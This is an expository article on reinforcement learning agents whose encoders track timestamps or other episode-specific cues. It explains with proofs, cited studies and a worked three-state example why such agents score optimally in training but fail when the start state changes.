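# Over-specified state representations in reinforcement learning: how encoders keyed to timestamps fail when the start state changes

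## Background: states, observations, encoders and episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. An agent that works from camera images or game screens usually compresses each image into a much shorter code and uses that code to choose its action. An over-specified state representation is a code that tracks a detail of the training episodes, such as the number of steps elapsed, in a way that misleads the agent when an episode starts differently. The agent may earn full reward in training, but when it starts from another state it can repeat the actions it learned, step for step, and fail, even though the rules and the goal are the same. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*,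 where they mostly write it as "over-specific".

### The reinforcement learning problem

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a T-shaped maze with two goals at its far end, one green and one purple. In the starting cell, the agent sees a green or purple signal, and its task is to walk to the goal of the same colour. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for every time step. The agent can observe its location throughout, but it sees the signal only in the starting cell.

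The state is everything about the maze at a given moment that affects what can happen next. Here, it consists of the agent's cell and the colour of the rewarded goal. An action is a move available to the agent. The transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward function gives the agent's numerical reward. An observation is the information the agent receives, which may not include the whole state. Halfway down the corridor, for example, the agent observes its location but no longer observes the colour. When each observation reveals the complete state, the standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP). Otherwise, it is a partially observable MDP.

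An episode is one run from a start state to an end, such as reaching a goal. The start-state distribution gives the probability that an episode begins in each state. In the T-maze, the starting cell is fixed and only the colour is random. Hüyük and colleagues write an environment as (σ, τ, ω, r), where σ is the start-state distribution, τ the transitions, ω the observations and r the rewards. This notation is useful because a test can change one component and keep the others fixed. For example, it can move the start state by changing only σ.

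A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish deterministic policies, which pick one action in each state, from stochastic ones, which give each action a probability. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards to come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent in the T-maze incurs the step cost eight times and then collects +1. The undiscounted sum is 0.2, and with γ = 0.99 the return is about 0.15. The value of a policy is its expected return, averaged over the start states and any other randomness. This average includes only the states that episodes reach, so a policy can be optimal in training and still choose badly in states it never meets there.

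On-policy methods evaluate or improve the same policy that generates the data, while off-policy methods can learn from data that a different policy generated, including an older version of the agent's own. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which both Hüyük and Suau use in their experiments, is an on-policy method. It collects a new batch of steps with the current policy, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how much a single update can change the policy. The deep Q-network (DQN) is an off-policy method that trains a neural network to estimate the expected return of each action in each state, using random samples from a memory of past steps.

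### Encoder and decision head

A lookup table with one entry per state would work for the T-maze but is impractical for screen images. In one set of experiments on the Atari game Pong, Hüyük and colleagues shrink each frame to an 80-by-80 greyscale image and stack the four most recent ones, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. Each decision therefore starts from 25,600 numbers. The encoder, a convolutional network (a kind of neural network suited to images), turns them into a code of 512 numbers. A much smaller network, the decision head, then uses the code to pick the action. Hüyük and colleagues call these two parts the recognition policy and the decision policy.

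Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also separates the encoder from the policy in its general formulation. The agent maintains an internal state z, and the policy chooses an action based on z alone. This z is distinct from the state of the world, and Murphy uses the same letter for both only under the simplifying assumption that observations reveal the world completely. The policy cannot recover information that the encoder leaves out of z, and anything the encoder includes can affect the policy's choice of action.

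Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that a representation with too much information can slow learning and make the best policy harder to reach, while one with too little makes it impossible to reach. Designers usually train the encoder and decision head together, end to end, instead of choosing the representation by hand. An error signal computed from the rewards adjusts the head's weights and passes back through the head to adjust the encoder's.

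The reward signal does not compare the code with the true state. If an encoder that counts frames and an encoder that locates the ball lead to the same actions, they earn the same reward. When the encoder and decision head are trained jointly, one also cannot tell from a poor score alone which of them caused it, which is the problem Hüyük and colleagues set out to solve. Some methods train the encoder separately, for instance on a prediction task, but then the designer has to decide what it should predict.

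### Critical, irrelevant and spurious features

Hüyük and colleagues classify image features by how they relate to the task. Critical features are those an agent must identify to act well, such as the obstacles in front of a mobile robot. Irrelevant features should never affect a decision. In their example, a self-driving car whose encoding includes the makes and models of surrounding cars may struggle when it meets a new model. Spurious features correlate with good performance in training but not afterwards. A robot might memorise background landmarks as cues for its manoeuvres, then fail on a new course without them.

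A feature can be both irrelevant and spurious. In a maze that the same authors built, the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach its goal. The door may be at the north end, centre or south end of a wall. During training, the north door is always red, the central one green and the southern one blue, and the key matches the door. In the test, the door and key are always grey. Colour is irrelevant because it has no effect on how the maze works. It is also spurious because an agent could get through every training maze by memorising one route per colour, without using the door's location, which is the critical feature.

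Time is harder to classify because its role depends on the task. François-Lavet and colleagues point out that a policy that depends on the time step is useful when only a limited number of future steps count. For example, an agent with two steps left should not set out for a prize ten steps away. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) treat the time step as part of the state in tasks with a fixed horizon. If there is no deadline and the frame count helps only because every training episode unfolds alike, the count is spurious. It is an episode-specific cue, meaning a feature tied to one trajectory or to progress along it. Timestamps and the backgrounds of game levels can both be cues of this kind.

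### Markov and minimal representations

The theory of state abstraction offers a standard for what a code ought to keep. A representation Φ assigns a code to each state, and the agent treats all states with the same code as one. In the definition of Suau and colleagues, Φ is Markov if any two states s and s′ with the same code satisfy, for every action a,

R(s, a) = R(s′, a) and Pr(next code | s, a) = Pr(next code | s′, a).

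The code then predicts the reward and its own next value as well as the full state does. Because the condition covers every state and every action, it holds however the agent behaves. A Markov representation is minimal if dropping any one of its variables would break the condition.

In the T-maze, the current observation is not enough to predict rewards, so Suau and colleagues define the state as the agent's whole history of signals, locations and actions. A representation that keeps only the initial signal and the current location is Markov and minimal, because the location determines where each move leads and the signal determines which goal is rewarded. Adding the latest action keeps the representation Markov but makes it larger than necessary. Dropping the signal breaks the Markov property, since two histories that reach the same goal after opposite signals receive opposite rewards. If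 the maze displayed a step counter, it would be superfluous, which Suau and colleagues define as appearing in no minimal representation. They also define a weaker condition, π-Markov, which has to hold only on the states that a particular policy π visits, so it can allow cues that the full condition would rule out.

Merging states is a much older idea than deep learning. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) gave an algorithm that groups the states of an MDP to form a smaller MDP that can be used to solve the original. Such groupings are based on bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if they yield the same rewards and lead, with the same probabilities, to equivalent states. A Markov representation in Suau's sense is essentially a bisimulation.

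*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares this criterion with four looser ones. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same authors, restates the scheme and what each criterion guarantees. Their results cover both planning in the reduced problem and Q-learning, which DQN builds on.

| What merged states must share | Is the best plan for the reduced problem optimal in the original? | Q-learning on the reduced problem |
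|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of each action under every policy | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The optimal value of each action | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Yes | May fail to converge unless the agent's behaviour is fixed, but its preferred actions are optimal |
| The best action only | Not always | Can settle on a worse policy |

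The last row is surprising, and Walsh and colleagues illustrate it with a grid world whose state has four variables: the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. The agent can move, or it can raise the colour or the counter by one. Raising either always incurs a penalty, and the penalty for raising the colour depends on its current value. A code that preserves the optimal value of every action must therefore keep X, Y and the colour. A code that preserves only the best action and its value needs just X and Y. X alone determines the best action, but planning with a code that keeps only X produces a suboptimal policy. A code can thus contain enough information to represent the optimal policy and still be a poor basis for finding it. None of the three codes keeps the counter, which is not a clock because it goes up only when the agent chooses to raise it.

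Ni and colleagues observe that an encoder trained end to end meets the third criterion in the table if the values learned on top of it are correct for every history and every action. This condition is demanding, because training supplies evidence only about the histories the agent has been through. The encoder is not guaranteed to meet the criterion on other histories.

### Observational overfitting and the two ways a code can fail

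Overfitting, in general, is good performance on the training data that does not carry over to new cases. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a name to one form of it, in which an agent overfits to the look of its training environments although the dynamics underneath are fixed. In their model every level of a game shares the same states, transitions and rewards, and level θ shows the state s to the agent as

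φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here f supplies what is common to all levels, such as the avatar and the monsters, g_θ supplies the decoration specific to one level, and h combines them into an image. The agent trains on a sample of levels, and the generalisation gap is its average return on those levels minus its expected return over all levels. The motivating case was *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the on-screen timer and background objects such as clouds, both of which change as the character advances through a level.

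Hüyük and colleagues use their four ingredients to define overfitting. An agent has overfitted if it loses little return in training but falls far short of the achievable return in the test, and the overfitting is observational if the two environments differ only in ω. Strictly, this definition excludes a change of start state, which changes σ and may leave every image unchanged. They still apply their vocabulary to that case. One of their worked examples changes the start state along with the colours, and one of their Pong tests changes the start state alone. The extension is reasonable because in both cases a feature that matched the state throughout training has stopped matching it.

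They then separate two possible causes of such a failure. An under-specified representation lacks information that the task needs, so no decision head could do well with it. For example, an encoder that registers only whether an image contains red, green or blue is useless when the test images are grey. An over-specified representation still permits good behaviour in the test environment. The loss arises in the trained decision head, which may respond differently to two images of the same state because the images differ in some other way. To tell the two faults apart, they measure how much of the lost return a new decision head could recover with the encoder unchanged.

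Hüyük and colleagues informally describe an under-specified code as having too few features and an over-specified one as having too many. This description fits a code with an extra feature, such as the colour of a door, better than it fits a code that holds only the time, which is about as sparse as a code can be. They still count the time-only code in their worked example as over-specified, because a different decision head could act perfectly on it even after the start state changes.

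## When a clock can stand in for the state

A code that holds only the number of steps elapsed is enough for perfect play if every episode begins in the same state and neither the environment nor the agent's policy involves randomness.

### The induction argument

Let s₀ be the start state. Nothing is random, so the transition function τ returns a single next state and the policy π returns a single action. The claim is that, for some function g, the state at step t is g(t) in every episode.

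At step 0 the state is always s₀, so g(0) = s₀. Now suppose that the state at step t is g(t) in every episode. The agent then always takes the action π(g(t)), and the environment always moves to

g(t + 1) = τ(g(t), π(g(t))).

Nothing on the right-hand side varies between episodes, so the state at step t + 1 also depends only on t. By induction, this holds at every step.

The action at step t is therefore also a function of time, α(t) = π(g(t)). An agent whose encoder outputs t and whose decision head stores the list α(0), α(1), α(2) and so on takes the same actions as the original agent and gets the same return. Every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so π can be optimal, in which case the agent that uses the list is optimal too. Noise in the images makes no difference, because the list does not depend on the agent's observations.

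Such a fixed list of actions is an open-loop policy. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) briefly make the same point in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, noting that an optimal policy can rely on time alone when the start state is fixed and transitions are deterministic. They add that open-loop policies can be easier to learn than policies that respond to the state.

These conditions are common in research environments. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark and taxonomy of randomness in reinforcement learning, classifies Atari games without added noise as fully deterministic. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that each game also starts in the same state, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of actions. A simulator that takes its random numbers from a seeded generator is also deterministic when the seed is fixed.

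### Codes that work under one policy

The Markov condition of Suau and colleagues covers every state and action, and a bare clock fails it. Their weaker condition, π-Markov, describes what the clock does achieve. Let S^π be the set of states that the policy π visits. A representation Φ is π-Markov if, for every state s in S^π and every action a that π might take there,

R(s, a) = R^π(Φ(s), a) and Pr(next code | s, a) = Pr^π(next code | Φ(s), a).

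The superscript π means that the calculation includes only visited states with the same code. A π-Markov representation is π-minimal if dropping any of its variables would break the condition. In the extreme case, an agent that always stays put has an empty π-minimal representation, because its position and reward never change.

Suau and colleagues prove that for any policy π, some π-Markov code, meaning a code tailored to that policy, uses only variables from the minimal Markov code, and sometimes fewer of them. In Proposition 2, they show that π-minimal codes can also contain superfluous variables, which appear in no minimal Markov code. Their proof sketch uses a variable that is perfectly correlated with the time step but otherwise irrelevant to the task. In a deterministic environment with a deterministic policy, that variable predicts every reward and transition, but it becomes useless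 once actions vary.

In the example grid world "Watch the Time", an agent walks from a start cell to a goal cell, earning +1 at the goal and losing 0.1 whenever it steps on a pink cell. It observes its location L and the current time step t. If it moves at random, it could be in many different cells at step 10, so only its location L₁₀ can predict the reward at that step. If it follows the optimal policy, it is always in the same cell at step 10, so t predicts the reward just as well.

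The clock fails the full Markov condition here only because it cannot predict the reward after a detour, when the same move at the same time may or may not land on a pink cell. It can predict its own next value whatever the agent does, since t + 1 always follows t. Under the optimal policy, L alone and t alone are both π-minimal, while the pair (L, t) is π-Markov but includes a redundant variable. The training return is the same for all three.

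Suau (2025) later renamed Markov representations "causal state representations" in *Breaking Habits*, because they include all the factors that govern rewards and transitions. In Watch the Time, the location is one of these factors, but the clock is not.

### Several starts: the lookup table

Varying the start state prevents a clock alone from standing in for the state, provided that the starts call for different actions. But if training uses N start states and some cue identifies which one began the current episode, the induction applies to each start separately, and the state at step t of an episode from start i is g(i, t). A lookup table with N × T entries, where T is the episode length, is then enough to act optimally throughout training.

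A table that stores one action for each start and time step can be small. With 100 starts, 100 steps and four possible actions, it has 10,000 entries of two bits each, or 2.5 kilobytes. An agent with memory can identify the episode from its first observation, but one without memory needs a cue that stays visible, such as a background.

*Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) treats each training level as an "instance", a function that deterministically maps a sequence of actions to states, observations and rewards. An agent trained on a limited set of instances has an incentive to encode whatever identifies each instance, along with the best policy for it, instead of a policy that works on any level. The identifying information may be cosmetic, such as the background theme in the platform game CoinRun, or part of the layout, for example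 if only one training level has two enemies before the first platform.

Machado and colleagues make a similar point about two common ways of varying the start in Atari games. One begins each episode with a random number of idle actions, from 0 to k, which gives at most k + 1 starts. The other picks one of k states prepared in advance, such as states from a human's game. The game remains deterministic after either kind of start, and they conclude that algorithms exploiting determinism by memorising still perform well.

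Sometimes the agent does not need to identify the start. In a corridor ten cells long, nine moves to the left bring it to the left-hand end from any cell, and from then on a clock works as it would with a single start. This takes extra steps, so it is a good strategy only when the penalty per step is small.

A memorised table grows in proportion to the number of starts, N, whereas a rule based on the state need not grow at all. This doesn't establish at what N the rule becomes easier to learn, and experiments suggest that the number can be high. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, report that Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents have a high capacity to memorise particular mazes and that random starts often fail to prevent it. In their own random mazes,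 Cobbe and colleagues still found a sizeable gap between training and test performance after training on 20,000 levels. With episodes of up to 500 steps, a complete table for those levels could need ten million entries. The gap is not enough to conclude that the agents had stored one, because they saw only a 9-by-9 patch around themselves and had to remember where they had been, which Cobbe and colleagues regard as a separate difficulty for generalisation.

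If each episode draws a new start state from a continuous range, the agent never uses the same row of the table twice. Memorising then helps only to the extent that nearby start states require the same actions.

### Other cues that can do the clock's work

A cue can stand in for the state without counting steps, as long as its value differs between any two steps that require different actions. Several features of ordinary environments meet this condition, but some stop tracking the correct action more easily than others.

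The sequence of past actions is the most reliable substitute for the state. If the start state is fixed and transitions are deterministic, this sequence determines the current state under any policy, even a random one. Both a clock and an action sequence depend on a known start state, but a clock also requires the agent to behave the same way every time.

A scrolling background can also stand in for the state. In Sonic, the clouds that Song and colleagues found highlighted slide backwards as the character runs forwards and stop when it stops. If the character paused, a timer would therefore no longer match its position, but the background still would.

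Body posture may play a similar role in simulated robots. Suau and colleagues point out that the widely used MuJoCo simulations are deterministic too, so an agent with a fixed policy can memorise the best action for each exact configuration of its body. They suggest this could explain why well-trained agents fail when started from states their own policy would not produce.

Even the agent's location can be a proxy for another part of the state. Suau's *Breaking Habits* describes a corridor task called Key2Door, in which the agent starts at location 2, goes back to fetch a key near the beginning of the corridor, and then walks to a door at the far end. The agent can observe whether it has the key, but from location 3 onwards it can ignore this, because during training it never gets that far without the key. Nearer the start, it crosses some of the same cells before and after picking up the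 key, so it can't infer from location alone whether it has the key. A clock would be enough everywhere on the route, because each step number occurs only once.

### How noise breaks the link

The inductive step fails when transitions are random. If τ can return more than one next state, a fixed sequence of actions no longer leads along a single path. The control-theory paper *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) uses this point to explain why decisions under uncertainty need to depend on the state as well as on time.

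Even a small chance of disturbance at each step adds up quickly. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of going differently from the memorised run. A run of 100 steps then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of avoiding any disturbance, and by step 69 half of all runs have been off course at least once. The clock reading is the same whether or not a run has been disturbed. An agent that misses one move in a maze may remain one cell behind the plan, and will then make its next turn one cell too early.

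The effect depends on the kind of noise. Machado and colleagues recommend "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, with probability 0.25 in their experiments. This changes nothing when the agent meant to repeat the action. But a plan that changes action 20 times has only a 0.75²⁰ chance, about 0.3%, of running exactly as intended.

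For linear systems, the performance lost by ignoring the state has an exact formula. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) considers a state x that evolves as x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t plus noise, where u_t is the action and the cost is quadratic. A sequence of actions fixed in advance can steer only the average state m_t. In the setting analysed there, the spread of the real state around that average has a constant covariance Σ̄, whatever the sequence. This spread adds tr(QΣ̄) to the expected cost of every step, where the matrix Q sets the penalty for deviations. The paper compares two policies that multiply by the same matrix at each step. The open-loop policy applies the matrix to m_t, which is a function of time alone, while the other applies it to an estimate of the current state based on past observations.

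When the noise is slight, most of a good policy can still be a memorised plan. *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that a planned sequence of actions, with a linear correction for deviations from the planned path, comes within order ε⁴ of optimal when the noise has size ε, provided that the agent replans after large deviations. A clock can supply the planned action but not the correction, which requires the actual state. Noise in training therefore penalises a clock-only encoder only slightly if uncorrected deviations have little effect on the return.

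Randomness in the agent's own actions, like noise in the environment, makes the clock a less reliable substitute for the state. PPO, for example, samples its actions during training, so early on the agent may be almost anywhere at step 50. The clock becomes reliable only as the policy becomes less random.

### When time belongs to the state

Time is part of the state in tasks with a real deadline, so removing every clock from the agent's input would be a mistake. Pardo and colleagues distinguish these tasks from ones where the time limit only makes training more convenient. When the task itself ends after T steps, an agent without a clock faces a partially observable problem, so they give it the remaining time, T − t, as an input.

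Pardo and colleagues use a task called the Last Moment problem to show why an agent may need a clock. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and it receives a reward of −1 at every further step. In an episode of ten steps, jumping at once yields 1 − 9 = −8, while jumping at the last step yields 1. The best policy is to wait for nine steps and then jump, which requires a clock because nothing else changes while the agent waits. They note that without a clock, the best the agent can do is stay in A.

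In other tasks, the agent needs to know both the time and its position. In their Queue of Cars, a driver has to cover nine slots to reach an exit before time runs out. Staying in the queue gives the car a 50% chance of advancing. Overtaking raises that chance to 80% but carries a 10% risk of a collision that ends the episode. The right moment to take risks depends on the remaining time and distance, and because progress is random, neither can be worked out from the other. A PPO agent that received the remaining time learned to adapt to both, while standard PPO settled on various inferior strategies.

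Time can also help an agent learn values even when the finished policy does not need it. In a grid world with two goals and a limit of three steps, a time-aware agent learned to head for the nearest goal if it could arrive in time and otherwise to stay put. An agent without a clock always set off for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. Pardo and colleagues observe that the optimal policy in this task does not require time information. But during training, the agent without a clock averaged over visits to the same cell with different amounts of time left, so it gave some value to goals it could not reach.

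Whether a clock is appropriate can depend on the objective alone. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before a 300-step limit, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". This works well if the objective is to maximise distance in 300 steps, but not if the robot is supposed to keep going, because it falls. When the objective is to keep going, they remove the clock and change the learning rule so that reaching the time limit no longer counts as the end of the task. The agent instead adds the estimated value of the state where the episode was cut off. An agent trained this way on episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

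A more recent case, *TabQL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is harder to classify. It replaces the value network of DQN with a pretrained model for tabular data, which estimates the value of an action from examples of recent experience without changing its weights. Adding the episode's time step to the state and action significantly improved performance in grid worlds. For tests across different starts, the researchers also added the initial state so that the model could distinguish trajectories with different beginnings, and performance again improved substantially. These two additions are the row and column labels of the lookup table described above.

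TabQL's input also included the current state, so it was not confined to such a table. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues supplied the model with successful trajectories from up to 50 initial conditions and tested it on five others. Returns rose and then stabilised as they added more trajectories, although a strict lookup table would have had no entry for an unseen start. This is good evidence against pure memorisation, but it does not show what the time step contributed. Liu and colleagues say the time step is useful because the best actions in these tasks depend on minimising the number of steps. That explanation is incomplete, since the shortest route from a given cell is the same at step 3 as at step 30 unless a deadline is close. The time step could have helped the model estimate values near the deadline or match a query to similar moments in stored trajectories.

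### A test for a needed clock

We can separate these cases by holding the situation fixed and changing only the time. Let x be everything about the world except the time, and let A*(x, t) be the set of optimal actions in situation x at step t. The agent can do without a clock if every x has at least one action that belongs to A*(x, t) at every step t where x can occur. Otherwise, the state must include the time.

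"Can occur" has to include detours and any starts the agent may face later, not just the states on its usual path. In Watch the Time, the best move from a cell is the same whenever the agent arrives there, so the agent doesn't need the clock, which helps in training only through correlation. In the Last Moment problem, the best action in state A changes at the final step, so the agent needs the clock. In the grid world with two goals, whether the agent needs the clock depends on which situations count. Under optimal play, the agent is never two cells from a goal with one step left, but a disturbance could put it there, and then it would need to know the time to see that it should stay put.

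Even when a task needs a clock, an encoder can learn to misuse it. If the start state changes, a countdown still gives the correct time to the deadline, but an agent that infers its position from the countdown may now be wrong. Checking for this requires a separate test of the agent that holds the time fixed and changes the situation. If the optimal action changes and the agent's action does not, the agent may be using the clock in place of the state.

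## What happens when the start state changes

Hüyük and colleagues describe a three-state environment small enough to work through this reliance on timestamps by hand. An agent that uses only the time earns the maximum return in training, but it earns less than a fifth of the possible return when an episode starts in either of the other two states.

### The environment and the timestamp encoder

The states are 0, 1 and 2, and the agent has two actions. Action 1 moves it from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 back to 0. Action 0 moves it from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 0, and has no effect in state 0. The agent receives a reward of 1 in state 2 and nothing elsewhere. Transitions are deterministic, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

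The agent can't stay in state 2, so the best it can do is get there quickly and then alternate between 2 and 1. The optimal policy is therefore action 1 in states 0 and 1, and action 0 in state 2. If v₀, v₁ and v₂ are the optimal returns from the three states, then

v₀ = γv₁, v₁ = γv₂, v₂ = 1 + γv₁.

The solution is v₂ = 1/(1 − γ²), v₁ = γv₂ and v₀ = γ²v₂, or about 5.263, 4.737 and 4.263.

At each step the agent sees an image with a noisy drawing of the current state's number and the time printed clearly in the top right corner. The timestamp encoder ignores the number. It outputs code 0 at the first step, t = 0, code 1 at odd steps and code 2 at later even steps. The decision head treats this code as the state, choosing action 1 for codes 0 and 1 and action 0 for code 2.

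Every training episode starts in state 0. The agent plays 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and passes through states 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, …, so the code matches the state at every step. The agent's return is γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = 4.263, which is optimal. An encoder that read the number perfectly would produce the same codes, actions and return.

### The same actions from a different start

Suppose an episode now starts in state 1. The rewards and the effects of the actions are unchanged, and the clock still starts at 0. The timestamp encoder produces the same codes as before, so the agent takes the same actions.

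| Step | State | Code | Agent's action | Best action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first action happens to be right, and the agent collects a reward at step 1. It should then step back to state 1, but it moves on to state 0 because in training it was always in state 1 at that time. From step 3 onwards it alternates between states 0 and 1, turning back each time it reaches state 1, one move from the reward.

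Starting in state 2 leads to the same loop by a slightly different route.

| Start state | States visited | Return | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training) | 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, … | 4.263 | 4.263 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.900 | 4.737 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1.000 | 5.263 |

Hüyük and colleagues give the figures for starts 0 and 1, and the last row follows from the same rules. (Their text describes the change as a move from start 1 to start 0, but their arithmetic goes the other way, as here.)

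Both new starts are closer to the reward than state 0, so a good agent would earn more from them. The timestamp agent collects one reward and misses all later ones, so it earns 1 − γ² of the optimal return, or 19%. With a discount factor of 0.99, which gives more weight to later rewards, it would earn only about 2%.

### A familiar state at an unfamiliar time

When the agent fails after starting in state 1, only the combination of state 1 and time 0 is new to it. The agent visited state 1 at every odd step of training, and every training episode included time 0.

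*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) distinguishes three kinds of state. A state is on-policy if the trained agent visits it when following its own policy from a training start. It is off-policy if the agent could reach it only by acting differently, and unreachable if no behaviour in the training environment leads there. State 1 is on-policy, but the pair "state 1 at time 0" is unreachable because every training episode starts in state 0, so the agent could not have found it by exploring.

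The next pair, state 2 at time 1, is also unreachable, because getting from state 0 to state 2 takes two moves. At time 2 the agent is in state 0, where it could have been at the same time in training if it had chosen action 0 twice. This pair and all later ones in the failed run are off-policy rather than unreachable, so more varied behaviour in training could have covered them.

Whether an agent failed because the state itself was new is often harder to determine. Witty and colleagues trained an agent on Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by traversing the line segments of a grid. When they started it on a board with one segment already filled in, its reward fell by an order of magnitude, although the board was closer to completion than usual. The agent could not have reached that starting state in training, even ignoring the clock, so the result doesn't establish whether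 it failed because of a misaligned cue or because it handles new states poorly in general.

The Key2Door task of Suau and colleagues is closer to the three-state case. In their 2023 version, the agent can't see whether it holds the key, so it has to remember whether it has passed the key's location. Training episodes start at the left end of the corridor, near the key, while test episodes start in the second-to-last cell, near the door. While exploring during training, the agent can reach that cell with or without the key, but once it follows the optimal route, it always has the key when it gets there. When they trained agents with PPO, the return from the new start rose at first, then fell as the agents settled on one route.

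Agents whose encoders are keyed to timestamps lack what Suau et al. call out-of-trajectory generalisation, the ability to act well on trajectories that are possible in the training environment but that the agent doesn't normally follow. Suau et al. distinguish this from coping with new rewards, observations or transition dynamics. Changing the start state is a simple way to test it because this immediately puts the agent on a different trajectory while leaving the rest of the task unchanged.

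### Resetting the clock

If the fault is misalignment, changing the clock should repair it without retraining. When the episode starts in state 1 and the clock starts at 1, the agent plays 1, 0, 1, 0, … and alternates between states 1 and 2, which is optimal. The table gives the return for every combination of start state and initial clock reading.

| Start state | Clock starts at 0 | Clock starts at 1 | Clock starts at 2 | Optimum |
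|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.263 | 0 | 0 | 4.263 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 4.737 | 0 | 4.737 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.263 | 5.263 |

The agent performs optimally from every start state when the clock reading matches the state, and poorly otherwise. Even from state 0, the start state used in training, it never reaches the reward with the clock at 1 or 2. This is worse than its result from either unfamiliar start state with the clock at 0.

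The repair works for any start state on the training route. As in the induction argument for a fixed start, g(t) is the state at step t in training. If an episode starts in state g(c) with the clock at c, the agent takes the same action it took there in training, so the next state is g(c + 1), and the agent continues along the rest of its usual route. Every state in the three-state environment is on the route, but in a maze the agent may start in a cell it never visited in training, and there may be no clock reading that produces the right actions from there.

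Hüyük and colleagues created this kind of misalignment in Pong. They added a frame counter to the screen and, in the test, began each game with 1 to 21 idle actions that did not advance the counter. When the agent took over, the game had moved on but the counter still showed the beginning. An agent that could see only the counter lost almost all of the achievable return.

### Why the agent does not recover

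After the first step, the timestamp agent's next action depends only on whether the time is odd or even. Its behaviour therefore has just two repeating patterns:

- **Rewarded loop:** state 1 at odd times and state 2 at even times.
- **Unrewarded loop:** state 0 at odd times and state 1 at even times.

The remaining combinations, state 2 at an odd time and state 0 at an even time, both lead into the unrewarded loop. The agent's own behaviour never takes it from one loop to the other, though a chance disturbance could move it into the rewarded loop.

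An agent whose encoder reads the state recovers with the same decision head. It reaches the reward in two moves from state 0 and in one from state 1, whatever the time. Suppose that both agents are in the rewarded loop and something shifts them from state 2 to state 0 just before they would collect a reward. From that point, the state-reading agent can still earn 4.263 instead of 5.263, a loss of one reward, while the timestamp agent earns nothing.

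The state-reading encoder has this advantage even when it makes errors. Hüyük and colleagues also consider one that reads the number correctly on 90% of steps and outputs a random code on the rest. With the same decision head, its return is 3.992 from state 0, 4.451 from state 1 and 4.978 from state 2. It scores lower than the timestamp encoder in training, where only the return from state 0 counts, but its return from state 1 is nearly five times as high.

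As in the ten-cell corridor, a fixed list of actions can begin by bringing the agent to a known state. Here, playing action 0 twice leads to state 0 from anywhere. If the agent then plays its usual list, it earns 3.453 from states 0 and 1, and 4.453 from state 2. A designer who expected varied starts might accept that. But if the agent is trained only from state 0, the two added actions would lower its return by 0.81 without any benefit during training.

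### When a changed start does little harm

In some systems, differences between starts fade without any correction. Consider a one-dimensional system x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t, where u_t is the action. If two runs use the same actions but start a distance e₀ apart, the action terms cancel, and after t steps the distance is

e_t = aᵗe₀.

With a = 0.9, the gap shrinks to about 1% of its original size in 44 steps. With a = 1 it stays the same, and with a = 1.1 it grows about 66-fold over the same period. A policy that responds to the state can change a, but a fixed list of actions can't.

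In *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024) tested fixed action sequences on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, whose start state varies randomly between episodes. Over 100 steps, the sequences performed about as well as soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm whose policy responds to the state. They also replayed a soft actor-critic agent's actions in a new episode without adjusting them to the state, so any difference in return came only from the new start. They conclude that fixed sequences can tolerate some variation in the start state if the system is stable. The same method can't balance an upright pendulum, because small errors grow unless the controller reacts to them.

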